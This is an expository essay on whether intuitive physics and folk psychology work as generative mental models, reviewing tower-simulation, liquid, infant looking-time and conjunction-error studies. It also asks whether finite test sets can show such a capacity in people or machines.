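# Intuitive Physics and Folk Psychology as Generative Models, and Whether Test Scenarios Can Cover Them

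## What it means to call everyday expectations a generative model

Intuitive physics is the set of untaught expectations people have about how objects move, collide, support and contain one another. Folk psychology, or theory of mind, is the everyday practice of explaining and predicting what people do from what they want, believe and see. People use both to understand even a simple scene, such as a customer reaching for a full mug of coffee on a tray that a waiter is carrying and that has begun to tilt.

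An onlooker can answer many questions about the scene without having seen this tray, mug or customer before. They can predict which way the coffee will run, whether the mug will slide before it topples, and whether a rubber mat on the tray would change that. They can also judge whether the customer is trying to save the mug or just wants her coffee, and whether she would have reached for it if she had been looking at her phone. If coffee lands on her sleeve, they can judge whether that was the waiter's doing or her own. *Dark, Beyond Deep* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2020) makes a similar point with a single picture of a room, from which viewers can tell things that the pixels don't show directly. They can tell that water is about to come out of a kettle, that someone stood the ketchup bottle on its head so that gravity would pull the ketchup toward the opening, and that there must be a glass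 table under the dog, since otherwise the dog would be floating.

Researchers now also give AI systems fixed sets of questions like these and count the right answers. How much we can learn from the count depends on what is actually in the onlooker's mind.

One possibility is that people memorize a list that pairs situations with outcomes, but the list would have to be very long. If ten features describe the tray scene (such as the tilt, the fullness of the mug and the surface of the tray) and each can take five values, there are 5^10, or 9,765,625, different scenes with just one mug on the tray.

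The other possibility is a generative model, an internal model that produces outcomes for a described situation, including one its owner has never met. It needs a description of the scene and a small set of rules for how any such scene develops. Three rules from textbook mechanics cover most of what the mug will do. Coffee stays level while the mug tilts, so it spills once the tangent of the tilt angle exceeds the gap below the rim divided by the mug's radius. The mug slides once the tangent exceeds the coefficient of friction between mug and tray. It topples once the tangent exceeds the radius divided by the height of the centre of mass. For a straight-sided mug with a radius of 4 cm, coffee to 1 cm below the rim, a centre of mass 6 cm up and a friction coefficient of 0.4, the thresholds are roughly 14 degrees for spilling, 22 for sliding and 34 for toppling.

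That is a prediction: first a spill, then a slide. A "what if" question takes one change to the description and another run. With a rubber mat and a friction coefficient of 0.9, the mug would not slide until about 42 degrees, so now it topples first. Explanation runs the same rules backwards. Someone who finds the mug lying on its side can infer that the tray was grippy or the mug top-heavy, and Bayes' rule gives the form of the inference:

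P(cause | outcome) ∝ P(outcome | cause) × P(cause)

The first term on the right comes from running the model forwards from a supposed cause, and the second is how likely that cause was to begin with. The same few rules can therefore answer all three kinds of question, whereas a list of outcomes would need a separate entry for each answer.

If people have a generative model of physics, it is approximate and seems to be probabilistic. Smith, Hamrick and colleagues point out in *Intuitive physics as probabilistic inference* that people consider a range of possible futures. They can tell that a ball almost knocked another into a goal, or that a stack of blocks is precarious though still standing.

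Predicting what the customer will do requires a different kind of rule. People tend to do what they believe will get them what they want. If she wants to keep her sleeve dry and sees the tray tilting, the rule predicts that she will reach out. If she is facing the other way, it doesn't predict a reach, because she doesn't know the tray is tilting. We can also use the rule to reason backward from what she does to what she wants. If she reaches while the tray is still level, we would infer that she wants the coffee.

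Researchers have worked this out most fully for objects and agents. Causes are a third domain, unusual in that it draws on the other two. To judge that the customer's grab caused the spill, a person compares what happened with what would have happened without the grab, which can only come from running the model. Gerstenberg and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Intuitive theories*, treat causal judgments about physical events this way, as contrasts between an actual and a counterfactual outcome.

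### Where the idea comes from

The idea predates the computer models that now implement it. In *The Nature of Explanation*, Craik (1943) proposed that thought translates outside events into symbols, derives further symbols from them, and translates the result back into an expectation about the world. He compared this to Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that looks nothing like the sea but combines oscillations of different frequencies to reproduce the rise and fall of the tide. Similarly, someone whose nervous system carried a "small-scale model" of reality could predict whether a bridge would hold a train without building it first. Craik offered this as a hypothesis and called the anatomical evidence for it scanty.

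He also said that any working model differs from the thing it imitates and so is bound to break down somewhere, a point that defenders of the idea do not always repeat. Human expectations break down when, for instance, many adults reason as though a moving object carried an inner force that gradually runs out, which is wrong by Newton's laws. A model can therefore be both generative and mistaken, so checking a machine's answers against physics is not enough to show whether it shares the human model.

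A second source is research on infants. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke and others hold that people have core knowledge, a few systems that emerge early and work automatically and unconsciously throughout life, each dealing with one kind of thing. Kinzler and Spelke (2007), in *Core systems in human cognition*, listed four, for objects, agents, number and geometry, with a possible fifth. Spelke (2024), in *Précis of What Babies Know*, lists six, adding places and social beings. The object system represents things as solid and as moving on continuous paths. The agent system represents people and animals as causing events and pursuing goals efficiently.

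The object system may have only a few rules, and they can fail in odd ways. Fei Xu and Susan Carey showed 10-month-olds a toy duck and a child's shoe that came out one at a time from opposite sides of a single screen. When they removed the screen, the infants seemed no more surprised to find one object than two, although they had noticed that the duck and the shoe differed. In an earlier experiment with two screens separated by a visible gap, infants did look longer at a single object, presumably because one object could not have crossed the gap unseen. The infants were tracking paths through space and ignoring what kind of object was on each path.

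Spelke gives a conditional answer to whether object knowledge is a generative model in the sense of the tray example. If the computational scientists Tomer Ullman and Joshua Tenenbaum are right that it resembles a video game's physics engine, which updates the position of every object step by step, then it is an internal model that works by simulation. The infant experiments are consistent with that proposal but could also be explained without it. Core knowledge itself is also disputed. Moore and Lewkowicz (2024) object that Spelke treats it as a product of evolution and doesn't explain how it develops in the individual. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Children and adults can suspend core principles about objects and agents*, report that people set such principles aside after seeing a small amount of counterevidence on a screen. This is evidence against fixed rules, but not necessarily against a generative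 model, since a model with adjustable rules would behave the same way.

The third source supplied the mathematics. Psychologists use the term intuitive theory for an informal, usually incomplete understanding of one domain, whose parts are causally connected and which people use to explain and predict events. Tenenbaum, writing with Thomas Griffiths and Sourabh Niyogi, compared such theories to grammars. A grammar is finite, yet it generates new sentences and guides how listeners interpret them. Similarly, a causal theory specifies a process that generates events and guides inference about their causes. Gerstenberg and Tenenbaum describe how to write intuitive theories as probabilistic programs, which are programs with chance steps in them. One can predict events by running such a program forwards, and explain an observation by conditioning the program on it. They list how people come to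 have these programs as one of the open challenges.

### How researchers test for it

The simplest benchmark for a machine is an item list, a fixed, finite set of test scenarios with an answer key. An item might read, "A full mug stands on a tray. The waiter raises the left edge. Which way does the coffee run?" The keyed answer is "to the right". The accuracy score is the number of answers that match the key divided by the number of items, so 87 matches out of 100 give 0.87. If every item offers two choices, a system that guesses will score about 0.5. The score is easy to compare across systems, but it doesn't show how a system reached its answers, and the key makes no allowance for scenarios on which sensible people would disagree.

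Infants cannot answer questions, so developmental psychologists measure how long they look. The violation-of-expectation method compares infants' surprise at a possible event with their surprise at a matched impossible one. Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon (2024), in *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm*, trace it to an experiment that Baillargeon and colleagues published in 1985. They showed 5.5-month-olds a screen that swung through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, until the infants lost interest. Then they placed a box in the screen's path. In the possible event, the rising screen hid the box and stopped against it at 120 degrees. In the impossible event, the screen swung through the full 180 degrees as if the box were no longer there. The infants looked longer at the impossible event, even though they had already lost interest in the full swing. The difference disappeared when the box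 was out of the screen's path.

One of the controls bears directly on generative models. In another experiment, infants of the same age watched a tall rabbit pass behind a screen with a window in its upper half. When the rabbit failed to appear in the window, they looked longer than when a short rabbit did the same. Infants who had first seen two tall rabbits, one on either side of the screen, showed no such difference. Margoni and colleagues interpret this to mean that these infants had worked out an explanation, namely that there were two rabbits and neither had crossed the window. If that is right, the infants did more than notice something odd.

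Critics have long suspected that longer looking reflects noise in small samples, or the pull of some visual feature. Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, put both suspicions to the test by pooling 76 studies of 1,899 infants aged 3 to 12 months. They defined the effect as

violation of expectation = looking time at the unexpected event − looking time at the expected event

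and found an average of about 2.1 seconds, or 0.29 standard deviations. For comparison they took the rise in looking from the last familiar event to a new but expected one, which measures the pull of visual novelty alone. That came to 1.7 seconds. The two effects were of similar size but varied with different things. Surprise at unexpected events was smaller in studies of older infants, while the novelty effect did not change with age; the novelty effect was larger in studies that let infants grow fully bored first, and the surprise effect was not. One statistical check suggested that studies with weak results had gone unpublished, and another found no sign of it, so the true effect may be somewhat smaller.

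These figures make it hard to argue that the effect is only noise or only novelty, but they do not show which expectation produced the longer looking in any given study. The more thorough critics focus on this problem. Paulus (2022) argues that the method rests on too many questionable assumptions and that infant psychology should abandon it. Margoni and colleagues, who acknowledge that their review is not neutral, agree at least that longer looking proves nothing until researchers have examined the alternatives. A looking-time difference is also an average over a group of infants for one pair of events, so it takes many such pairs to show that a rule is general.

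In Leslie's (2000) version of the classic test of folk psychology, Sally puts a marble in a basket, covers it and leaves. While she is away, Ann moves the marble to a box. A child is then asked where Sally will look for it when she comes back. The right answer is the basket. To reach it by reasoning, the child has to combine Sally's desire for the marble with her belief about where it is. Psychologists call this a false-belief test because that belief is now false. Sally's belief and the marble's real location lead to different answers, so a child who goes by the real location will say the box. But a child who had only learned the rule that people look for things where they left them would also say the basket, and an examiner could not tell from this one story whether a child had used reasoning or the rule.

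### The claim in four steps

That last difficulty is a small case of a general claim about tests, which one can set out as an argument:

1. The human capacity for intuitive physics and folk psychology is generative: it rests on an internal model that produces outcomes for situations a person has never met.
2. Such a capacity applies to an unlimited range of scenarios.
3. Any test contains a finite number of scenarios.
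4. So passing a test does not show that whoever passed it has the capacity.

The third step is a fact about tests. The second needs qualifying, because people tire and lose track, and no one could follow a tray with ten thousand mugs. "Unlimited" describes the rules rather than people's ability to apply them, just as a grammar sets no maximum sentence length even though every speaker eventually runs out of breath.

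Researchers dispute the first step. In its favour, *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* (2023) reports that people who did well on one kind of physical inference also did well on others with quite different contents. Neither spatial ability nor working memory accounted for this pattern, and the pattern predicted performance on a new task. These results suggest a shared, flexible resource but do not establish that it is a simulator. On a rival view, people often rely on visual cues and rules of thumb that happen to work in familiar cases.

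The fourth step is also disputed, mostly in arguments about machines. *From Word Models to World Models* (Wong, Grand and colleagues, 2023) noted that the language models of that time could do impressively on one set of inputs and then fail completely after trivial changes to the same material, as one would expect if a system can pass a test without the capacity being tested. The paper also describes the opposite view, held by the most committed believers in scaling up such models, that a system that predicted human language well enough would have to build an internal model of the thinking behind it. On that view, a long enough run of right answers is evidence of an internal model, though never proof.

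## Predicting whether a tower of blocks will fall

The best-known evidence that people have a generative model of physics comes from experiments with towers of toy blocks. In *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013) proposed that people have an "intuitive physics engine", a mental counterpart of the software that moves objects in video games. That software starts from the position, shape and mass of each object, applies simple rules of motion over a fraction of a second, updates the scene and repeats, rather than solving equations to find where everything will end up. Because the result only has to look right, programmers take shortcuts, such as not enforcing the conservation of energy directly. Battaglia and colleagues suggested that the mind takes shortcuts too, since people handling everyday objects usually need a quick answer more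 than an exact one.

### How the engine produces a judgment

Someone looking at a tower cannot see exactly where every block is. The model therefore takes the true layout and shifts each block by a small random amount, which gives one version of the tower that the viewer might have in mind. An ordinary physics engine then runs this version forwards under gravity, friction and collisions, sometimes with a slight push added to stand for a draught or a knock. The model repeats this with fresh random shifts, works out the answer to the question for each run, and averages the answers:

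J = (1/k) × [Q(outcome 1) + Q(outcome 2) + … + Q(outcome k)]

J is the predicted judgment, k is the number of runs, and Q is the query, or what the question asks about the final state of the blocks. Three parameters control the runs: σ, the uncertainty about where the blocks are; φ, the size of the unseen forces that might disturb them; and μ, how much heavier some blocks are than others.

Suppose the model draws ten noisy copies of one tower and seven of them fall. If Q is 1 for a fall and 0 otherwise, J is 0.7. On a rating scale from 1 ("won't fall") to 7 ("will fall"), that corresponds to 1 + 6 × 0.7 = 5.2, so the model predicts that people will lean towards a fall without being sure of it. In their tests, Battaglia and colleagues used a finer query, the proportion of blocks that fell. If six of the tower's ten blocks fell in each of the seven falls, J would be 0.42. The lower number is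 not a problem, because a correlation measures whether the towers that people rate higher also get higher values from the model, even if the two use different units.

The same ten runs can also answer other questions. The model predicts the direction and distance of the fall from the average final position of the fallen blocks. If one colour of block is heavier, the model changes the masses in the description and runs the scene again. Smith and colleagues add that the same query can be applied to the current scene to answer "where is the ball?" or to a simulated scene to answer "where will the ball be?" Answers that come from one set of runs must also obey the laws of probability, a consequence that experiments on conjunction errors later tested.

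Answers vary less when they are based on more runs. For a tower that falls in 70% of simulations, the standard deviation of J over k runs is √(0.7 × 0.3 / k), or about 0.20 with five runs and 0.05 with a hundred. Battaglia and colleagues estimated from the scatter in people's answers that each judgment rested on roughly three to seven runs. That is few enough to partly answer the worry that simulation would be too demanding for the brain, although the estimate assumes that the scatter comes from simulation.

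### Five experiments

In the first experiment, 13 people saw 60 towers of ten blocks, six times each, and rated how likely each was to fall. Their average ratings correlated at 0.92 with the model's predictions. The model fit best with σ at a fifth of the length of a block's shorter side and φ at about the force of a light tap. Participants saw what happened to the tower after each rating, but they did not improve with practice, and ten other people who got no feedback gave nearly the same ratings (a correlation of 0.95). So the participants probably had the ability before the experiment.

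People's ratings, converted to yes or no, matched what the towers did only 66% of the time. When Battaglia and colleagues removed the model's uncertainty by setting σ and φ to zero, it calculated the true outcome, but its correlation with people's ratings dropped to 0.64.

For example, one delicately balanced tower in the set stayed up, yet people rated it among the most unstable of all, as the model predicted. Almost any small change to its layout brings it down, so nearly all the noisy copies fall. The opposite mistake, judging that a falling tower will stand, is rare because noise can topple a standing pile by upsetting any one joint, but it has to correct every unbalanced joint to make a falling one stand. A pile of four single blocks, for instance, stands only if all three joints are balanced. If noise leaves each joint balanced with a probability of 0.8, independently of the others,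 the pile stands with a probability of 0.8³, or about 0.51.

The other four experiments changed the question or the scene. In each, Battaglia and colleagues also tested a version of the model that lacked one relevant piece of information.

| Question to participants | Full model's correlation with people | Reduced model | Its correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will it fall? | 0.92 | No uncertainty | 0.64 |
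| Which way will it fall? | 0.80 | No uncertainty | 0.61 |
| Will it fall, if some blocks are heavy? | 0.80 | All masses equal | 0.63 |
| Which way, if some blocks are heavy? | 0.78 | All masses equal | 0.41 |
| Which colour falls off a bumped table? | 0.89 | No obstacles on the table | 0.68 |
| The same, with the bump's direction shown | 0.86 | No obstacles, direction ignored | 0.58 |

In the second experiment, ten people turned a line on the screen to show where the tower would land. Their average answer was within 45 degrees of the model's for 89% of the towers. The third and fourth experiments used pairs of towers that differed only in the arrangement of heavy and light blocks. The heavy blocks weighed ten times as much as the light ones, and only their colour distinguished them. People gave different answers for the two towers in a pair, so they were not judging by shape alone. The differences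 between their answers correlated with the differences between the model's, at 0.73 for falling and 0.50 for direction.

In the fifth experiment, the hardest test, ten people looked at red and yellow blocks of various shapes on a table, imagined a bump strong enough to knock at least one block off, and judged which colour would lose more. The researchers showed each of 12 block arrangements on five tables, four of which had low obstacles along some edges. The model predicted how people's answers would change when the same blocks stood on a different table (0.88). It predicted the effect of a different bump direction less well (0.64), and ignoring bump direction lowered its overall fit only from 0.86 to 0.82, a drop that could be due to chance.

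### Why several questions count for more than one

A correlation of 0.92 on one question would be weak evidence that people have a generative model. Someone who had learned only that tall, lopsided stacks tend to fall might rate 60 towers similarly. But that rule doesn't predict which way a tower will fall, or what happens when some blocks are heavier or the table is bumped. Adding a separate rule for each case would produce the long list that a generative model is supposed to replace. Battaglia and colleagues tested this alternative by fitting combinations of visible features, such as the number, positions and heights of the blocks. These combinations predicted people's judgments less well than the simulation did in all five experiments, and in another where every tower had the same height, even though the researchers refitted them each time. For the simulation, the researchers kept the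 value of σ from the first experiment, changing μ only when the blocks' masses differed and φ only when people had to imagine a bump.

Another alternative is to rely on memory of past cases, which works in simple settings. Smith and colleagues describe a model that judged which of two colliding objects was heavier about as well as people do, using a weighted average of just 50 remembered collisions. But towers can take so many more forms that few new ones will closely resemble any a person has seen.

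The engine can also be used to infer the cause of an outcome. Hamrick, Battaglia and colleagues (2016), in *Inferring Mass in Complex Scenes by Mental Simulation*, showed 81 people towers in two colours, let them watch each tower fall or stand, and asked which colour was heavier. People were right 82% of the time. The model computes its answer with Bayes' rule. Suppose a tower falls in eight of ten simulations if the green blocks are heavier and in two of ten if the purple ones are. If the two possibilities were equally likely beforehand and the tower falls, the probability that green is heavier is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8.

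These probabilities correlated at 0.93 with people's choices. When the researchers replaced the simulated chances of falling with people's own "will it fall?" ratings for the same towers, the correlation was 0.95. This suggests that people predict and explain with the same mechanism, whatever that mechanism is. Both correlations overstate the agreement, though, because the model and the people usually picked the right colour. The simulation's correlation with how hard people found each tower was only 0.25, with a margin of error that included zero, compared with 0.60 for people's own ratings.

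Another reason for caution is that the researchers chose the query for each question themselves and gave the model the blocks' true positions plus noise, so it never had to find the blocks in a picture. More importantly, flexibility does not require simulation. *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* points out that rules could be about as general, provided they covered physical behaviour that recurs in many kinds of scene. They would still predict outcomes for new towers. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that people have a generative model than that the model simulates events step by step.

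### Networks that recognise falling towers

The most serious rival of that period was a program that did no simulation. Lerer, Gross and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Physical Intuition of Block Towers by Example*, used a game engine to render small towers, some of which collapsed, and trained convolutional networks on the images. A convolutional network learns from labelled pictures which visual patterns go with which label, without being programmed with forces or rules of motion. Their network reached 89% accuracy on rendered towers and 67% on photographs of real ones.

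Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *A Comparative Evaluation of Approximate Probabilistic Simulation and Deep Neural Networks*, then compared simulation, networks and people on the same piles of blocks. They trained two kinds of network, LeNet and AlexNet, on 200,000 images of four-block piles. LeNet is a small network designed to read handwritten digits. AlexNet is larger, and they trained one version from scratch and another that had already been trained on ordinary photographs. They then tested the networks on piles of three and five blocks without retraining them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

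| | Four blocks, stable | Four blocks, unstable | Three blocks | Five blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38.0 | 92.9 | 76.5 | 59.0 |
| Simulation | 40.7 | 99.0 | 72.0 | 56.0 |
| LeNet | 91.3 | 89.0 | 50.5 | 64.0 |
| AlexNet, trained earlier on photographs | 94.5 | 94.7 | 51.0 | 78.5 |

On four-block piles, the networks were far more accurate than people. People called most of the stable piles unstable, as the balanced-tower illusion would suggest, and so did the simulation, whereas the networks were about equally accurate on stable and unstable piles. LeNet correctly judged 93% of even the most precarious-looking stable piles, which people and the simulation consistently predicted would fall. Cutting its training set to 1,000 images lowered its accuracy to 69%, close to the human level, and made its answers correlate better with people's, but it still showed no asymmetry between stable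 and unstable piles.

With three blocks, the order reversed. People and simulation were more accurate on these piles than on four-block ones, while both networks fell to chance. A test with only four-block piles would have shown AlexNet 29 points ahead of people but not the reversal.

Zhang and colleagues chose the simulation's noise settings to match people's judgments on four blocks, so the close agreement there is partly a result of that choice. The results for three and five blocks are more informative, because the researchers kept the noise in block positions the same and only scaled the push to the number of blocks. The networks that failed were from 2016 and had been trained on piles of one height, so the results don't count against networks in general. The network that Lerer and colleagues trained on piles of two and four blocks had some success with three, and Zhang and colleagues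 acknowledged that more varied training might bring networks closer to people.

### Water and honey

Blocks are easy for a physics engine to simulate because each keeps its shape. If people can simulate whatever they meet, they should also be able to simulate liquids. *Modeling human intuitions about liquid flow with particle-based simulation* (Bates, Yildirim and colleagues, 2018) represents a liquid as a small set of particles. At each time step, the model calculates how crowded each particle is by its neighbours, uses that to calculate pressure and friction, and moves the particle accordingly. Increasing the friction and adding some stickiness makes the simulated liquid behave like honey instead of water. The model fit people's answers best overall with about 50 particles, whereas a video game may use thousands.

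In the first experiment, 65 people looked at a liquid above randomly arranged obstacles and estimated how much of it would end up in the right-hand basin. They consistently underestimated the energy of a splashing liquid. An accurate simulation of water correlated with their answers at 0.76, and one with damped motion at 0.92. For honey, the best version of the model reached 0.86. A cruder simulation that treated the liquid as a handful of marbles did nearly as well, at 0.88 for water and 0.84 for honey, so this experiment could not show how much detail people's predictions contain.

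For the second experiment, Bates and colleagues picked scenes in which water and honey would end up in very different places, and asked 21 people how much of the liquid would land in a cup. The water model's predictions correlated with people's answers about water at 0.57, and the honey model's with their answers about honey at 0.81. When the researchers swapped the models, the correlations fell to around zero, which shows that people took into account which liquid it was.

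The simplest alternative was a rule that liquid runs straight down and follows the surface of anything in its way. Its predictions correlated with people's answers about honey as well as the particle model's did (0.79), but its correlation for water was −0.22. The marbles matched the particle model on water but did much worse on honey. A convolutional network trained on thousands of such scenes reached 0.46 for water and zero for honey. Only the particle simulation did well with both liquids. As with the towers, this breadth supports the simulation account, but the support is weaker here because the results don't rule out that people simulate water and use the simple rule for honey.

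### How video models hold physical information

All of these studies infer what is inside a mind from its answers, but researchers can examine the inside of an artificial network directly. Joseph, Garrido and colleagues did this in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (February 2026) for two families of large networks, V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2, which learn by filling in hidden parts of videos. Their main tool was the linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a quantity, such as the direction of a moving ball, from a network's internal activity.

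A classical physics engine stores an object's velocity as two or three numbers and uses them for every purpose. Joseph and colleagues found that the networks instead spread direction of motion over some 40 to 50 dimensions of activity. Changing activity along one dimension barely altered the direction that a probe read out, leaving it more than 80 degrees from the target, while changing all of them together brought the error below half a degree. The networks also did not seem to reuse direction when separating possible from impossible events. The activity that carried this distinction lay almost at right angles to the activity that carried direction, with an overlap of 7 to 13%.

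The two abilities did share some parts of the network. Both appeared about a third of the way through it, and both got worse when the researchers blocked the parts there that compare neighbouring moments in a video. Accuracy at telling possible events from impossible ones fell from 78% to 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Joseph and colleagues conclude that the networks hold physical information in a distributed form, specific to each task, and they take this to favour accounts in which people reason about physics using rules of thumb. The evidence supports the first conclusion well, but the second goes far beyond it, because how a network stores motion is not direct evidence of how people do. The study does show that a system can tell possible events from impossible ones without the compact, reusable variables of a physics engine.

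A follow-up, *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (Alam, 2026), found that physical plausibility took up only two or three dimensions in a smaller network, which appears to conflict with the earlier result. Adding a single vector to the network's activity switched the verdict on any video to "possible" or "impossible". But the verdict came from a probe, and the vector was that probe's own direction, so adding enough of it was bound to change the verdict. The probe was also right only 70% of the time without the added vector, compared with 85 to 95% in the larger V-JEPA 2 networks, so there was less information to find.

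Distributed storage may not rule out simulation. In *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) trained a network to predict the next frame of a simple world in which two discs drift across a field of view. Probes could read the discs' positions from the network's activity, but pushing the activity along the probes' directions did not make the network predict the frame that would follow from moving a disc. When the researchers instead learned a mapping from disc positions to the network's activity and overwrote the activity with the result, the network predicted the right frame. It could therefore be set to a chosen situation and run from there, as a simulator can, although its internal variables were not those of a physics engine.

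Other AI systems simulate physics explicitly. The one in *Asking the World* (2026) takes a video, builds a matching physics simulation, and answers questions by running experiments in it. In one case it first modeled an object as rigid, then switched to a soft-body model after detecting that the object deformed.

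## Conjunction errors and the limits of simulation

The tower experiments are good evidence that people have a general model of physics, but flexible rules could have produced many of the same answers. A sharper test is to look for answers that a simulator could never give. One candidate is the conjunction fallacy, the error of judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. In the early 1980s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave people a description of a woman named Linda, who cared about social justice, and 85% of them judged that she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This is an error because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

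A simulator avoids this error automatically. Suppose a pink sphere is falling toward a hole in a lawn while a cannonball flies toward it, and someone runs the scene ten times in their head from slightly different starting points. In eight runs the cannonball hits the sphere, which lands on the grass six times and in the hole twice. In the remaining two runs the cannonball misses, and the sphere drops into the hole. The sphere ends up on the grass in six runs out of ten, and those are the same six in which the cannonball hits it and it ends up on the grass, so both probabilities come out at 0.6. If the sphere had reached the grass in one of the misses too, "grass" would rise to 0.7 and "hit and grass" would stay at 0.6. The numbers can't go the other way, because every run with both events is also a run with the sphere on the grass:

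P(hit and grass) ≤ P(grass)

This holds no matter how inaccurate the simulations are, so imprecise perception can't explain a violation. Someone who ran new simulations for each question might occasionally break the rule by chance, but averages over many people and scenes should not.

### The cannonball and the sphere

Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and colleagues (2020), in *Broken Physics*, showed people scenes of this kind. Each clip lasted about 0.7 seconds and stopped well before the two objects could meet. In the first experiment, 60 people saw eight such scenes twice, with unrelated scenes in between. On one viewing they rated the chance that the sphere would end up on the grass, and on the other the chance that the cannonball would hit the sphere and the sphere would then end up on the grass. Their average rating was 37.4% for the grass alone and 44.7% for the conjunction, although a conjunction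 can't be more likely than one of its parts. Averaged over the eight scenes, 72% of the participants rated the conjunction higher.

Participants may have misread the question. Someone who takes "and" to mean "or", or who hears "if the cannonball hits the sphere, how likely is the grass?", can rate the conjunction higher without making a mistake. The second experiment therefore tested three wordings with 180 people. One asked how likely it was that "both will happen" and mentioned the grass before the collision, which makes an "if" reading less natural. The average difference was 7.2 points and hardly varied with the wording.

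In the third experiment, 100 people judged three new kinds of scene. The table shows their average ratings in percent, with those from the first experiment for comparison.

| Scene | Single event | Conjunction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannonball and sphere | Sphere ends on grass: 37.4 | Cannonball hits it, and it ends on grass: 44.7 | 7.3 |
| Two balls flying toward a bucket | Blue ball lands in bucket: 33.1 | Balls collide, and blue lands in bucket: 43.2 | 10.1 |
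| One ball flying over an upright tube | Ball ends in tube: 31.0 | Ball hits a backstop and ends in tube: 34.7 | 3.7 |
| Still picture of a small tower | Tower stays standing: 40.0 | Red block is heavy, and tower stays standing: 44.8 | 4.8 |

The error with towers is the most awkward result for the simulation account, because the evidence for that account comes largely from towers. But the researchers chose these three designs after piloting several, and *A Generalization Test of Conjunction Errors in Physical Reasoning*, which followed up the first report of the effect, found the error in some new set-ups and not in others. So the error occurs in quite different scenes, but nobody knows how often it would occur in scenes drawn at random. The physics error also seems to have a different cause from other conjunction errors. Ludwin-Peery and colleagues mention later work in which people who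 made larger errors about Linda also made larger errors about dice, but the size of their physics errors was unrelated to either.

### Missing blocks and reversed events

The same team described two further failures in *Limits on the Use of Simulation in Physical Reasoning* (2019) and then in a journal article, *Limits on simulation approaches in intuitive physics* (2021). To test for one of them, the team showed 100 people an unstable tower of ten blocks and asked which of four pictures showed it after it collapsed. The three wrong pictures had a block too many, one to three blocks too few, or blocks of the wrong shape or colour. Simulating the collapse requires tracking every block, so people who did it should notice these errors. People got 6.33 of 14 right on average, compared with the 3.5 expected from guessing. When the wrong pictures contained an extra block or had the two colours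 swapped, people did no better than chance.

This is weaker evidence against simulation than it looks. The original tower stayed on the screen, so people could have solved most items without any physics, by counting and comparing blocks. They failed anyway, so they may have been careless at comparing pictures.

The other failure is in judging which of two events will happen first. Sixty people watched the first two seconds of clips showing two separate chains of events, such as a red ball and a blue ball each rolling down its own series of ramps, and judged which ball would reach the ground first. They were right on an average of 4.77 of 12 clips, significantly fewer than the 6 expected by chance. A simulation moves all objects forward by the same time step, so it should get the order of events right when the paths are predictable.

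The researchers had adjusted the scenes until the ball that would land second looked as if it was winning, because it was faster, further along or had fewer obstacles left. They call the scenes adversarial and accept that few possible scenes would fool people this way. Their method was an adversarial search, meaning that they looked for scenarios on which a given system, in this case people, fails. Such a search can't show how common an error is, but their argument requires only that the error exists. A defender of simulation could still say that people simulate the first few seconds and then pick whichever ball is ahead.

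### Reasoning that needs no simulation

Davis and Marcus (2014), in *The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Cognitive Models*, had already argued that simulation is both too weak and too strong to explain human physical reasoning. It is too weak because people know many things that they could work out by simulation only slowly or not at all. To simulate several objects being shaken hard in a closed box, for example, a simulator has to follow every collision, and the work grows with each object added. Someone who knows that things in a closed container stay there can conclude at once that the objects are still inside, however many there are.

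An updated version of the critique, *Physics Engines as Cognitive Models of Intuitive Physical Reasoning* (Davis, Marcus and colleagues, 2021), adds a case in which simulation can't start. An airline loses a locked suitcase with a shirt in it, and three days later the suitcase turns up in the wrong city, battered but still locked. Its owner can be sure that the shirt is inside, but can't reach that conclusion by simulating the journey, because nobody knows what happened to the suitcase on the way.

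There is some evidence that people use a rule when it would be easier than simulation. Davis and Marcus point to a 2013 experiment by Smith, Dechter, Tenenbaum and Vul in which people watched a ball bounce around a table and predicted whether it would reach a red or a green target first. A simulation model matched their answers in most layouts. But when every possible path led to one target before the other, people reached the answer much sooner than the model did, presumably because they could see that the ball couldn't reach the other target first.

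The critique is that people predict less accurately than a simulator with slightly blurred vision should. Their accuracy also depends on how they answer. When the string of a swinging pendulum is cut, people are fairly good at placing a bucket to catch the weight. But when they draw its path, they often get even the general shape wrong, though if people are simulating, both answers should come from the same simulated flight.

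Davis and colleagues also object to the choice of scenes. Battaglia and colleagues introduced their theory with stacks of dishes, branches that might not hold a child and badly packed grocery bags, but tested it on rectangular blocks, which physics engines handle well. The high correlations therefore come from a small and favourable part of everyday physics, and a theory of the mind has the same coverage problem as a test for a machine. Davis and colleagues also go beyond their evidence when they conclude that simulation is at most a small part of physical reasoning, because they concede in the same paper that it is currently difficult or impossible to say what fraction of this reasoning people do by simulation.

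### Simulating only part of the scene

The most direct reply to the conjunction experiments is *Partial mental simulation explains fallacies in physical reasoning* (Bass, Smith and colleagues, 2022). Its proposal is that people simulate only the objects they judge relevant, and that the wording of a question affects which ones those are. "Will the cannonball hit the sphere, and will the sphere then land on the grass?" mentions the cannonball, so everyone includes it. "Will the sphere land on the grass?" doesn't, so people sometimes leave it out and imagine the sphere falling undisturbed. If s is the probability that they include the cannonball when the question doesn't mention it, then

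P(hit and grass) = P(hit) × P(grass | hit)

P(grass) = s × [P(hit) × P(grass | hit) + P(miss) × P(grass | miss)] + (1 − s) × P(grass | miss)

In the ten runs described earlier, the conjunction came to 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, and the sphere never reached the grass without a hit. With s at 0.87, the rating for grass alone is 0.87 × 0.6 + 0.13 × 0, or about 0.52, which is below 0.6. Each answer comes from a coherent simulation. The error arises because the simulations are of different scenes, so the runs behind one answer are no longer a subset of the runs behind the other.

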